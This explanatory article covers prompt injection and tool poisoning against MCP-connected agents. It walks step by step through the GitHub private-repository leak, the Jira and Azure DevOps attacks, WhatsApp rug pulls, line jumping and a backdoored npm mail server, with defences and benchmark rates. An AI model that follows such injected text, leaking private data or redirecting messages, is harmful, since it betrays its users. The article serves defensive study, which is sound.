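# Prompt injection through tool and MCP output when a language model can write files, run commands or send email

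## How text returned by a tool can become an action

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker puts instructions in text that the model will process during a task, so that the model does what the attacker wants instead of, or as well as, what its user asked. When models could only answer questions, the usual result was a false or embarrassing answer. Developers have since connected models to tools that change files, run programs and send messages, and injected instructions can now make a model use those tools.

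An agent is a language model run in a loop, proposing actions and receiving their results. The model only produces text. Some of that text is a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. The ordinary software around the model, called the harness, may carry out the request and return the result to the model.

### One turn of the loop

InfoQ (2026) describes how the loop works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex packs background information and the user's message into one object and sends it to the model, which returns a stream of output. If the output contains a tool call, Codex runs the tool with the given arguments, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a closing message for the user.

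When a support worker asks an agent to summarise ticket 4812, the harness sends the model that request and a list of available tools. The model outputs a call to the tool that fetches tickets, with 4812 as the argument. The harness fetches the ticket, appends its text to the prompt and runs the model again on the longer prompt. The model then outputs either a summary or another tool call, based on input that now includes the words of whoever wrote the ticket.

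Tool outputs stay in the prompt for some time. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* explains that the prompt grows with the conversation and that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. Any of those calls can bring in untrusted content, meaning text that someone other than the user or developer could have written. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* says that when the user sends a follow-up message, the next prompt includes the entire history, with all earlier tool outputs. Hostile text in a ticket the agent read in the morning can therefore still influence how it handles a request in the afternoon, unless the harness has dropped or condensed the older material.

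The harness also manages permissions, so software outside the model can refuse a call. But the harness receives a tool name and some arguments, with no record of which sentence in the prompt led to the call. A request to open a customer's file looks the same whether it came from the support worker or from the ticket.

### How MCP carries a server's text to the model

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting AI applications to tools and data. The host is the AI application a person uses, such as Claude Desktop or Visual Studio Code, and it contains the harness. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to the host, either from the same machine or over the internet. The host creates a separate component, called a client, to communicate with each server. The latest revision, from July 2026,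 removed the opening handshake and the sessions that older descriptions of MCP show, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), but text still reaches the model by the same routes.

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) treats the separation of clients as a security boundary, so a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers. That boundary is useful between programs, but the host gathers context from all its clients, and the model processes the combined text. A paragraph from the ticket server can appear next to a description of the mail server's tools. If the paragraph leads the model to call the tool for sending email, the host routes the call to the mail server, even though the two servers never communicate directly.

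A server's text reaches the model in two ways. Before any tool can run, the client asks the server for its tools, and the server returns a name, a plain-language description and a parameter schema for each. The Model Context Protocol project's overview for developers explains that the host merges the lists from all its servers into one registry that the model can access. The server's operator controls these descriptions and can hide malicious instructions in them, an attack called tool poisoning. Tool results arrive later, when the host adds them to the conversation. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), results can contain text, images, audio, links and embedded documents. Clients should also pass on errors from failed calls so that the model can correct its request, and these errors can carry outside text too.

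Tool results can contain injected instructions even when the server is trustworthy. A ticket server that works as its developers intended still returns whatever the customer typed.

The MCP specification requires servers to "sanitize tool outputs" and advises clients to validate results before passing them to the model. These checks can block injected text when a tool declares the structure of its output, because a field that must contain a number cannot contain a sentence. But the body of a support ticket must allow any sentence a customer might write, so it is hard to say what a sanitised version would be.

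### Instructions and data in the same stream

Web developers faced a similar-looking problem with SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. If a website builds a query by pasting a visitor's input between quotation marks, a visitor can type a quotation mark to close the string early, and the database then treats the rest of the input as a command. One remedy is escaping, which marks such characters as ordinary text. A parameterised query is safer still because the program sends the command with an empty slot and supplies the value separately, so the database never interprets the value as a command. Both remedies depend on SQL's grammar, which defines where a value begins and ends, and on a database engine that enforces it.

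The software developer Simon Willison drew on this parallel when he proposed the name "prompt injection" on 12 September 2022. The day before, Riley Goodside had shown that text submitted for translation could make GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, print a phrase chosen by the attacker instead of translating. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) hoped for a model interface with one parameter for instructions and another for data. He later updated the post to report that Niel Thiart had pointed out an OpenAI model that already accepted instructions and input separately, and that injections in the input still worked. Another update reported that Goodside had tried presenting the input as a quoted string, and that Brian Mastenbrook had found a way past it. Four days after the first post, in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) wrote that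 he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably. By April 2023 he considered separate parameters for instructions and data extremely difficult, if not impossible, to achieve with the current architecture of language models.

A language model can treat text from a tool as an instruction because it predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the tokens before it, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Developers can tag each stretch of text with its source and train the model to give the user's words priority over a tool's. This training makes models follow injected text less often, sometimes much less often, but it only instills a tendency. Nothing enforces the separation between instructions and data as a database engine can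 for SQL queries. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, probed the internal states of four open models and found that these tracked who was speaking mainly by how the text sounded, and far less by its tag.

Better tagging would help a model identify where text came from, but it would not settle what the model should do with the text. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) states that "A message is not inherently an instruction or data." The paper's example is an agent whose system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, forbids sharing project details outside the organisation. If the user asks for a summary of some emails, a given email is data for the summary. In another context, the same email implies a directive to share the details, which conflicts with the developer's rule. Support tickets often raise the same problem. The model should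 report "Please change my delivery address" if the user wants a summary, but act on it if the user asks it to deal with the ticket. The sentence contains no character to escape, and a filter that removed every request would also remove those the model is meant to handle. Blocking known attack phrases works little better because, as David C points out, an attacker can reword them endlessly.

In Goodside's demonstrations, the person typing was also the attacker. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, February 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker places instructions in content that the model will read while doing someone else's task. The attacker needs no access to the victim's application and can put the text on a web page or in a public code repository where the application will retrieve it, or email it to the victim. Greshake and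 colleagues demonstrated attacks on Bing's chat service, on code-completion engines and on applications they had built on GPT-4. They compared processing untrusted text to executing arbitrary code, because the text could influence which other tools the application called and how.

### The confused deputy

Computer security has an older name for this kind of failure, the confused deputy. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler, which translates source code into a form a machine can run, was installed in a system directory called SYSX. It had permission to write there because it kept usage statistics in that directory, as Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) recounts. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive optional debugging output, and one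 user named the billing file. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write to that file and allowed it to overwrite the billing records.

No access rule failed. A University of Texas lecture on the case, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, traces the damage to the compiler's two sources of authority. It could write to the user's directory on the user's behalf and to system files on its own authority. The user supplied the name of a system file, and the compiler used its own authority to write there. A confused deputy is a program that has legitimate authority and is tricked into using it by someone who lacks it. The compiler's power over SYSX was ambient authority, which applies to any resource the program can name, without a specific grant for it.

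Least privilege, the principle that a component gets only the permissions its task needs, would have limited the compiler to its statistics file and protected the billing records. A user could still have ruined the statistics file by giving the compiler its name. Hardy preferred capabilities. Instead of a file name, the user would pass the compiler a grant to write to one file, so a user with no grant for the billing file could not make the compiler write to it. For agents, a capability is a grant, held outside the model, to perform one kind of action within a stated scope.

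An agent usually works with its user's credentials. Someone who writes a ticket has none of them, but if the ticket leads the model to request an action, the server that receives the call finds valid credentials and complies. An ordinary access check does little to prevent this. MCP's specification, in its guidance on tools that keep state, such as an online shopping basket, warns that a basket's identifier "is a name, not a capability" and says that an authenticated server should check the caller's authorisation on every call. This protects against a stranger who guesses the identifier, but not against an injected instruction, because the caller is the user's own application and the check passes, as it did at Tymshare.

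A programmer could repair Hardy's compiler, but David C argues that a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy" and that designers should plan to limit the damage. He recommends dropping a model's privileges to those of whichever party's information it is processing, a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. An agent working on a customer's ticket could then look up that customer's order, as the customer could, but not anyone else's. Many people want an assistant that reads mail from strangers and sends replies from its owner's account, but such an assistant would break this rule.

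### One ticket and four sets of tools

Ticket 4812 contains a customer's complaint about a missing refund, followed by a paragraph addressed to any software that processes the ticket. This paragraph presents an extra action as a normal part of handling the case, and the model is assumed to follow it. The agent can always read tickets and the customer database, and the table adds one tool at a time to that read access.

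| Tools | What the attacker can reach | Can the user undo it? | Does it persist? | Does it spread to other people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | The content of the summary; private records, which enter the agent's context but have no direct way out | Yes, if someone notices the false summary before acting on it | Not in the agent, though the ticket can work again at the next reading | Only if someone passes on the summary |
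| Plus file writing | Any file the agent may change, including documents, program code and its own saved instructions | Usually, with backups or version history | Yes, until someone finds and restores the altered file | Yes, if other people or their agents use the file |
| Plus a shell | Whatever the account running the agent can read, change or connect to, including stored passwords and access tokens | In part: the owner can rebuild the machine and replace credentials, but cannot recall copied data | Yes, through altered programs or settings | Yes, through any shared system the credentials open |
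| Plus sending email | Private records, which the agent can now send out; the trust that recipients place in the sender | No, once the message has left the organisation | In recipients' mailboxes; the agent itself is unchanged | Yes, directly |

A tool labeled read-only is safer than other tools only if the label is accurate. Each time a tool fetches a web page, it sends an address to an outside computer, and that address can contain private data. Whether such a tool is read-only therefore depends on whether it sends anything out, not on its name. An application that automatically loads images or links from the model's answer can send private data out in a similar way, without a tool call.

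If an agent can write files, an injection can last beyond the session in which it arrived. Greshake and colleagues described an injection that copies itself into an assistant's memory and so returns in later sessions, and a file of saved instructions can serve the same purpose. A shell lets the agent run commands on the computer directly, and write access to files can come close to this if another program later runs a file the agent changed. How much a shell exposes depends on the account it runs under and on any sandbox, an operating-system or network boundary that limits what a process can access.

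Email does less to the machine than a shell does, but it is the least reversible item in the table. The harm also depends on which tools are combined. An agent that can read the customer database has no direct way to leak it unless it can also send data out. An agent that can send mail but can't read anything private is a nuisance. If an agent can do both, an attacker can use it for exfiltration, the movement of private data to a place the attacker can read. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that an assistant that reads incoming mail and sends outgoing mail can also pass the injection to other people's assistants, as a computer worm would.

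### Three factors in the expected harm

The example assumed that a hostile ticket arrived and that the model followed it. Put those two chances back, and the expected harm of a task is roughly a product:

expected harm = P(hostile text arrives) × P(the model follows it, if it arrives) × harm of the actions available

Screening sources and filtering input reduce the chance that injected instructions reach the model. Training the model and marking untrusted content reduce the chance that it follows them. The model's privileges determine how much harm its actions can do. David C suggests planning for the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the tools.

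Suppose, hypothetically, that one ticket in a thousand is hostile, the model follows hostile text one time in fifty, and the agent processes ten thousand tickets a year. Ten of those tickets are hostile, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent. If a single attacker sends two hundred attempts, the chance rises to 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98 percent, even though the model still follows hostile text one time in fifty. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, so it overstates the chances of an attacker who sends the same text every time and understates those of one who learns from each failure. The probability that a ticket is hostile and the probability that the model follows it both depend partly on how hard the attacker tries. The harm an attack can do depends on permissions that the agent's owner sets beforehand, which the attacker can't expand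 by rewording the ticket.

The factors partly depend on one another. A web search tool brings in more text from strangers, which raises the chance that an injection reaches the model. If an agent can edit its own saved instructions, a successful injection can plant hostile text there for the next session. An agent with more permissions is also a more attractive target, so adding permissions can increase the number of attempts as well as the harm from a successful one.

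The owner cannot remove every permission that an attacker could misuse without also making the agent less useful. A support agent that cannot send email cannot answer customers, so a person has to send each reply. A company that bought the agent to save that labour will be tempted to restore the permission.

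## The GitHub MCP server and the leak of private repositories

In May 2025 two security researchers tested what an injected instruction could make an agent with broad permissions do. They chose GitHub, where developers keep software projects in public or private repositories. Anyone with an account can file an issue (a bug report or suggestion) in a public repository, and anyone can read its pull requests (proposed changes to its files). GitHub's official MCP server lets an agent read issues and files and create pull requests on behalf of the account's owner.

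Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), by Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner, describes the demonstration. The researchers set up an account with several private repositories and one public repository, which contained a simple Pacman game. They connected GitHub's server to Anthropic's chat application, Claude Desktop, using Claude 4 Opus, a very recent model at the time.

### From a public issue to a public pull request

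The attack had five stages:

1. An outsider files an issue in the Pacman repository. It looks like a suggestion for giving the project's author more credit, and it asks for material from the author's other repositories.
2. The owner asks the agent to look at the open issues in the public repository.
3. The agent fetches the issues, and the outsider's text enters the prompt.
4. The agent follows that text and reads the private repositories with the owner's access.
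5. The agent creates a pull request in the Pacman repository that contains what it has read, where the attacker or anyone else can see it.

The pull request revealed the name of a private project, Jupiter Star, and the demo user's salary and plan to move to South America. The user had typed one harmless request, and the attacker had never communicated with the agent directly.

Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, so an attentive owner could have stopped the agent at stage four. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner say that many users choose "Always Allow" instead and stop watching, but they give no figure. They show that the attack can work but don't give a success rate. They also report that many off-the-shelf injection detectors miss the attack, but the disclosure includes no measurements to support this, and Invariant Labs sold a competing product.

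### Every call was permitted

No component malfunctioned. The server returned the issue as its author had written it. GitHub checked the owner's credentials before releasing the private files, and the owner was entitled to read them and to open a pull request in the Pacman repository. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the attack exploited no bug in the server, and that the agent could reach private information because the server works on the user's account.

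The harm came from the order of the calls and from the stranger's text that prompted them. GitHub could check whether the account had permission for each call, but not whether the owner wanted it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) likewise says that a valid credential may open a system without establishing which actions its holder has authorised. SC Media, a security trade publication, suggests that companies check, for every write operation their agents can perform, whether the tool verifies that the user requested the action or only that the agent may call it. GitHub's server verified only permission, as did the compiler at Tymshare.

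Milanta and Beurer-Kellner call such a sequence a "toxic agent flow" and conclude that GitHub alone could not fix the problem by patching its server. The server might mark strangers' text more clearly, which could make the model less likely to follow instructions in it. But the server has no access to the host's other connections or to the owner's request to the agent.

### What a narrower token would have changed

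A program that uses GitHub on someone's behalf presents a token, a string of characters that replaces a password and carries a set of permissions. In the demonstration, the token gave access to the private repositories as well as the public one. GitHub issues fine-grained tokens, which an owner can restrict to chosen repositories. In the Hacker News discussion *GitHub MCP exploited*, the commenter losvedir argued that anyone who gives a model a credential should expect it to do whatever that credential allows and should therefore create a token for just the repository in use.

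| Token | Can the agent read the private repositories? | Can it publish in the public one? | What the attacker could still achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| All repositories, read and write | Yes | Yes | The leak that Invariant Labs demonstrated |
| All repositories, read-only | Yes | No | A leak through some other tool on the same host |
| Public repository only, read and write | No | Yes | Unwanted changes to the public project |
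| Public repository only, read-only | No | No | A false or misleading answer to the owner |

If the token had covered only the Pacman repository, GitHub would have refused the request at stage four, and the model would have obtained nothing private even if it had followed every instruction in the malicious issue. This protection doesn't depend on the model's judgement or on anyone recognising the attack.

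A read-only token would have blocked the pull request at stage five, but the private text would already have been in the prompt by then. If the owner had also connected a mail server or a tool that fetches web pages, the agent could have sent the text out through either one. Whether a read-only token prevents a leak therefore depends on every other tool in the host, including any the owner adds later.

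Narrow tokens are inconvenient because a developer with a dozen projects has to change tokens when moving between them. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner accept the principle of least privilege but consider token permissions too rigid in practice. They propose a rule that software outside the model enforces during the session. Whenever the agent calls a repository, the software compares the owner and repository name with those in earlier calls and raises a violation if either differs. In the demonstration, the agent's first call would have named the Pacman repository, so the rule would have caught its first attempt to open a private one.

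This rule lets the owner keep one broad token and use the agent on any project, one per session. It would also stop the agent from copying a fix between two of a developer's own repositories, even if no stranger had written anything in either. A less restrictive rule would need information-flow tracking to determine where the text behind each call came from. The per-session rule also relies on a list of the tools that act on repositories, and it does not cover any tool missing from that list.

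### Willison's lethal trifecta

Three weeks after the disclosure, Willison (2025) warned in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. In the GitHub case, which he used as an example, the private repositories held the private data, the public issue contained the untrusted content and the pull request was the way to communicate externally. GitHub's server provided all three, so the owner was at risk even without connecting another server.

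The test is useful because an owner can apply it to a list of tools before any attack occurs, without estimating how well the model resists injection. Removing any one of the three elements prevents the theft. The one-repository token removes the agent's access to private data. An agent that ignored issues from strangers would not have read the injection, but it would also have been less useful for handling bug reports.

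External communication is the hardest of the three to rule out. Willison says a tool could send data out in almost limitless ways, including through a link that the user clicks. He notes that vendors promptly fixed almost all earlier attacks of this kind on their products, usually by closing the channel through which the data left. When users combine their own tools through MCP, no single vendor can close these channels for them.

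He is also sceptical of products that claim to catch, say, 95 percent of attacks, because he considers that a failing grade in web security. An attacker who can keep trying needs to get past the filter only once.

### State changes and the Agents Rule of Two

The trifecta concerns data theft, so an agent without all three parts of it can still do serious damage. Suppose the Pacman owner switches to a token that covers only the public repository but allows changes to its files. The agent no longer has access to anything private, but a malicious issue could still lead it to delete the game's code or add a harmful program that players then download.

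Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October, builds on Willison's test and covers such changes. The rule lists three properties:

- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Meta says an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. Property C covers both deleting a file and sending one to a stranger. Property B is also broader than Willison's first element, since it includes systems that are sensitive for reasons other than secrecy.

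The Pacman agent with its new token clearly has A and C, and whether it also has B depends on what the owner counts as sensitive. Meta permits A and C together on the assumption that the agent has no access to sensitive data or systems, as in a test environment. A public repository from which people install software differs from a test environment because damage there can reach everyone who uses the program. An owner who reads B as only "private data" would let this agent run unattended, but one who also considers what would happen if somebody altered the repository would conclude that the agent has all three properties.

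### Agents that need all three

Many useful agents can't pass either test. A maintainer's agent that fixes reported bugs in a product with private code has to read strangers' reports, open that code and submit a change. *Microsoft Azure DevOps MCP Flaw Lets Hidden PR Comments Hijack AI Review* (The Hacker News, 2026) says of agents that "most useful ones have all three" elements of the trifecta. Bowley, in *Does the “lethal trifecta” kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents*, argues that people underestimate how much the problem limits what such agents can be used for.

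Meta would let an agent have all three properties only if a person approves its actions or another reliable check validates them. Meta's hypothetical travel assistant reads the web and holds the user's private information, so it asks for confirmation before it books or pays for anything. It visits only web addresses that come from trusted sources, not ones it composed itself. For a coding agent that works unattended on a company's internal systems, Meta would instead filter the input by author. On GitHub, such a filter would show the agent issues from colleagues and withhold those from strangers.

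An agent can also start a new session with an empty context, or give up one property partway through a session. In Meta's example, an agent first uses the internet without access to private data, then permanently loses the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. Hostile text from the web may still be in its context, but the agent can't send anything out. To prevent damage as well as theft, the harness would also have to remove the tools that change those internal systems, since Meta's property C covers both making changes and communicating externally.

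Meta concedes that the rule is a poor fit for some uses people want, such as background processes that approval requests would disrupt. It also warns that users may confirm a warning without reading it, and choosing "Always Allow" makes that lack of review permanent. Meta is researching oversight agents that could take over some of the approvals, but if those agents are language models reading the same hostile text, an attacker may be able to mislead them too. Meta therefore largely concedes the objection for agents that must run unattended with all three properties.

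### A support ticket in Atlassian's Jira

Less than a month after the GitHub disclosure, Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger (2025) of the security company Cato Networks demonstrated a similar attack on Atlassian in *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian’s Model Context Protocol (MCP)*. Atlassian's Jira Service Management lets people outside a company submit support tickets for employees to handle. The researchers submitted a malicious ticket as an outsider. When a support engineer processed it with a Claude model connected to Atlassian's MCP server, the agent used the engineer's permissions to fetch internal data and wrote that data into the ticket, where the outsider could read it.

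A token limited to one repository would have contained the GitHub attack because GitHub sets permissions separately for each repository. A help desk may not be able to divide access as easily. If one queue holds tickets from many customers, an engineer's agent that can access only that queue can still copy one customer's details into another's ticket. Containing that attack would require limiting the agent to a single ticket or customer, as in David C's suggestion that an agent should drop to the privileges of whoever wrote the text it reads.

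Waizel and colleagues also describe a hypothetical attack in which an attacker who has taken over a business partner's email account submits a request for a new feature. When a product manager uses an MCP tool to draft a response, the agent adds a comment to every open issue, with a link to what appears to be an internal document. The next day, an employee clicks the link, which installs malware on their computer. Willison's test would not cover the agent's part in this attack because the agent leaks nothing, but the comments are a change of state and so fall under Meta's property C.

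Atlassian responded to the risks of MCP with an undated note to customers. It calls the use of MCP clients a "customer-elected action" and recommends least privilege, logging, vetting tool sources and human approval before any action that changes data. It mentions no change to Atlassian's server. Willison's *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian’s Model Context Protocol (MCP)* points out that Atlassian had promoted the server as keeping data secure and within permissions. The attack stayed within permissions because it used the engineer's.

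Waizel and colleagues suggest blocking MCP calls that create, add or edit anything, or raising an alert for them. Blocking these calls would prevent the agent from writing into the ticket, but it would also prevent the automatic replies that many companies would want the agent for. Raising an alert would keep the replies but might come too late to stop a leak.

### A hidden comment in Azure DevOps

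In July 2026 Manifold Security described the same pattern in Microsoft's official MCP server for Azure DevOps, a service that hosts code, internal wikis and pipelines (automated jobs that build and test software). The Hacker News reports that a contributor to one project could put instructions in the description of a pull request, inside a kind of comment that the web page doesn't display. The server passed the full description to the reviewer's agent, so the agent received instructions that the reviewer didn't see on the page.

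In Manifold's demonstration, the agent was asked to review the pull request. It ran a pipeline in another project, read a confidential wiki page there and posted the page as a comment on the pull request. The reviewer had access to that project, but the attacker did not. Manifold reproduced the attack with GitHub's Copilot CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, both set to run tools without asking. An attacker also needs permission to contribute to a project, so the attack is less open to strangers than the one on GitHub. It could still matter a great deal within a large company, because reviewers are often more senior than the people whose work they review. No public report describes its use outside Manifold's tests.

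Microsoft already had a partial defence, called spotlighting, in which the server wraps untrusted content in markers to help the model distinguish it from instructions. It had applied this to wiki pages and build logs but not to the tool that returns pull request descriptions. On 21 July, The Hacker News found that the gap was still in the source code and that no fixed release was available. Microsoft called the behaviour "a known class of AI risk" and did not say whether it would change the code. It advised customers to limit access to projects and to review proposed changes before giving them to an AI tool. Reviewing the changes on the ordinary web page will not reveal the hidden text.

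Manifold tested the version of the server that runs on a user's own machine, but not Microsoft's hosted version. It told The Hacker News that the cause is in the server's code, which would imply that the hosted version is exposed too. Microsoft has directed people who use Claude Desktop, Claude Code, ChatGPT or Cursor to the local server until those clients can connect to the hosted one.

In April, before the disclosure, Microsoft (2026) announced labels that show which of the hosted server's tools are read-only and which are destructive. These labels can help a harness decide when to ask for approval. They offer less protection against this attack, because reading a wiki page is read-only and posting a comment isn't destructive.

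The Hacker News recommends leaving pipeline runs, wiki reads and comment posting out of a code-review agent's tools. However, a reviewer may well want the agent to post its findings as comments. A token limited to the project under review would allow this while keeping the other project's wiki out of reach. Underhill (2026), in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, suggests requiring human approval for sensitive actions such as access across projects. This would suit reviewers who sometimes need a second project, provided they read the request before approving it.

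## Malicious tool descriptions and malicious servers

In the GitHub, Jira and Azure DevOps attacks, the server worked as its developers intended and returned text that an outsider had written. An attacker can also supply the server itself. The owner installs it expecting a useful tool, and the attacker then controls both the tool's description and the code that runs when the agent calls the tool.

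In its *MCP Security Notification*, published on 1 April 2025, Invariant Labs coined the term "tool poisoning" for attacks through a tool's description. Six days later, the company demonstrated such an attack on WhatsApp.

### A fact of the day and a redirected message

In Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), an agent is connected to two MCP servers. It uses a legitimate server to read and send the user's WhatsApp messages. The other server belongs to the attacker and offers a tool that returns a random fact of the day. If the client shows tool descriptions at installation, the user sees one harmless line for this tool and approves it.

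The attacker's server gives that description only on its first launch. The next time it starts, the client asks for its tools as usual and receives a new description for the same tool. The new description contains a false technical rule that WhatsApp messages must go to a certain number for relaying and must include earlier chats. Invariant Labs calls this kind of switch a "rug pull", and found that clients did not notify users when a description changed.

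When the user next asks the agent to message a friend, the model calls the legitimate sending tool with the attacker's number as the recipient and the chat history in the body. WhatsApp's encryption doesn't prevent this, because the attacker is the recipient. The message can contain only what the agent has already fetched into its context, but an agent that has just checked for new messages will have fetched a lot.

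Cursor and Claude Desktop both ask the user to confirm a call before it runs. In the demonstration, Cursor's dialog showed an unfamiliar phone number and what seemed to be a one-word message, "Hi". The stolen text was out of view to the right, and the dialog showed no scrollbar. A careful user could have noticed the wrong number, but people who pick recipients from a contact list rarely know the numbers by heart. Invariant Labs reports that the attack worked easily but gives no success rate.

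### Why the poisoned tool need never run

The attack worked even though the agent never asked for a fact of the day. In *Jumping the line*, the security company Trail of Bits explains that a tool's description reaches the model as soon as the client connects, before there is any call for the harness to check or the user to approve. Trail of Bits calls the attack "line jumping" for this reason.

Refusing every call to the attacker's tool therefore does not protect the user. A log of tool calls would show only normal use of WhatsApp tools. Invariant Labs points out that sandboxing the attacker's server does not prevent the attack either, because the attack relies only on that server's description. The harmful action uses the WhatsApp server's authority, which makes that server another confused deputy.

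In Trail of Bits' own example, a poisoned tool description made the model start every shell command with an extra command that opened the user's home directory to every account on the machine. The clients and models that Trail of Bits tested, including Claude Desktop, followed the instruction while using other tools. A user who read the proposed command might have spotted the addition, but Trail of Bits notes that people tend to consult an assistant about things they don't know well.

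A poisoned description can also stay dormant. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) describes one that takes effect only when the user types an ordinary phrase such as "thank you". The model then forwards the whole conversation to the attacker. A brief test of the server may not trigger the attack.

### How often models followed poisoned descriptions

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that measures how often such attacks work, built from 45 real MCP servers and 353 of their tools. Each of its 1,312 cases pairs an ordinary user request with one poisoned tool. The researchers put the poisoned tool's description in the system prompt alongside those of the server's legitimate tools, gave the model the request and recorded the tool calls it proposed. They counted an attack as successful only when the model used a legitimate tool to carry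 out the attacker's action.

The descriptions came in three types:

| What the poisoned tool does | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Imitates a common function, such as telling the time, and demands an unrelated action first | 36.7% |
| Poses as a background check that applies whenever the user does something related, such as creating a file | 26.7% |
| Changes an argument in a call that the user wanted, such as the recipient of an email | 46.7% |

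The WhatsApp attack belongs in the last row. Wang and colleagues suggest that a changed argument is harder for models to detect because the tool call still matches the user's request.

OpenAI's o1-mini followed the attacker most often, in 72.8 percent of cases overall. DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 also exceeded 70 percent, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate was 34.3 percent. The lowest rate was 5.1 percent. The paper lists 20 "agents" but only 16 models, because the researchers ran four sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning mode both on and off. Reasoning made every size more vulnerable, raising the smallest model's rate from 14.0 to 41.8 percent.

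When attacks failed, the models had most often ignored the poisoned text, so a low success rate did not mean that a model had recognised the attack. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in under 3 percent of cases.

Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the percentages describe agents from 2025, not current ones. Even for the 2025 models, they could be too low or too high. Wang and colleagues wrote their attacks from general templates and did not optimise them against a particular defence, so a persistent attacker might have succeeded more often. But they also counted calls that the model only proposed, some of which a harness or an attentive user would have blocked.

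A side experiment in the same paper, relevant to anyone comparing benchmarks, took attacks written for tool results in an earlier benchmark, InjecAgent, and put them into tool descriptions. On the smallest Qwen3 model, the attack success rate fell to 0.1 percent with reasoning and to zero without it. An instruction in a tool result reaches the model in the middle of a task, while an instruction in a description is one entry in a long list, with no indication of when it applies.

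Invariant Labs had run into the reverse problem in April. Its second experiment used a WhatsApp message from a stranger instead of a malicious server. The text from the first experiment failed until the researchers made it look like part of the chat data, and then the agent leaked the user's contacts. They guessed that models give tool results less weight than tool descriptions, whereas Wang and colleagues think results are more prominent because they come last. Neither explanation has much evidence yet, but a model's good score against hostile results is clearly a poor guide to how it handles hostile descriptions.

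### A server that copied outgoing mail

Postmark is a service for sending email from software. In September 2025 a developer using the name "phanpak" published a package called postmark-mcp on npm, the public registry for JavaScript code. It copied the name of Postmark's own MCP server, which the company offered on GitHub but had never published on npm. The Hacker News (2025) reports that version 1.0.16, on 17 September, introduced code that sent the developer a blind copy of every outgoing email.

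Postmark says that the impersonator "built trust over 15 versions" before adding the backdoor, but ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September, only two days before the backdoor appeared. Koi, the security company that found the backdoor, put the package's downloads at about 1,500 a week and called it the first malicious MCP server seen in real use. Downloads overstate the number of victims, since automated systems often fetch the same package repeatedly. The developer later deleted the package from npm, which prevents new installations but leaves existing copies running.

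This was ordinary malware. The agent called the sending tool with the right recipient and text, and the server's code then added another recipient. No hostile instruction reached the model, so the mail would have leaked even if the model had resisted every injection. A confirmation dialog would not have helped either, because it would have shown the call exactly as the user intended it. In the WhatsApp attack, by contrast, the wrong number appeared on the screen.

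The package needed only permission to send email. Even a sandbox that let the server contact only Postmark would probably have failed to stop it, because a blind copy leaves through the same mail service as the original. The mail service could limit recipients, which would work for internal notices but not for password resets, which have to reach any customer.

### What OX Security found in half a million components

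These cases show what an attacker can do, but not which method attackers prefer. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OX Security analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. The components came from npm, the Python registry PyPI, MCP servers and agent skills, which are packages of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task.

Among the MCP servers that OX flagged as suspicious, 22 percent contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, and 16 percent contained code that runs as soon as someone installs or imports the component. Among flagged skills, the figures were 26 percent and zero. An owner who defends against only hostile text or only this kind of hostile code will therefore miss many of the flagged servers that contain the other.

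OX sells security products, and it used its own criteria to flag items. The percentages describe those flagged items, not all servers. If OX flagged one server in a hundred, 22 percent of those would be about one in 450 of all servers. Infosecurity Magazine doesn't give the number flagged, so readers can't tell from its account how likely a randomly chosen server is to contain an injection.

OX also found that 82 percent were malicious in the first version it observed. The article doesn't state the base for this figure either, but the only sensible reading is 82 percent of the malicious or flagged servers. A defence that monitors these servers for changes has no clean version to compare against, so it records the malicious description as normal and raises no alert as long as the attacker doesn't change it.

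The figure probably understates how useful it is to watch for changes. The first version OX observed may not be the first one published, so a study that began in July would count a server that turned malicious in June as malicious from the start. A scanner would also find nothing to flag in a server like the fact-of-the-day one until its description changes. Even so, most users who install a bad server probably get one that is already malicious.

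### Malicious manifests and contaminated outputs

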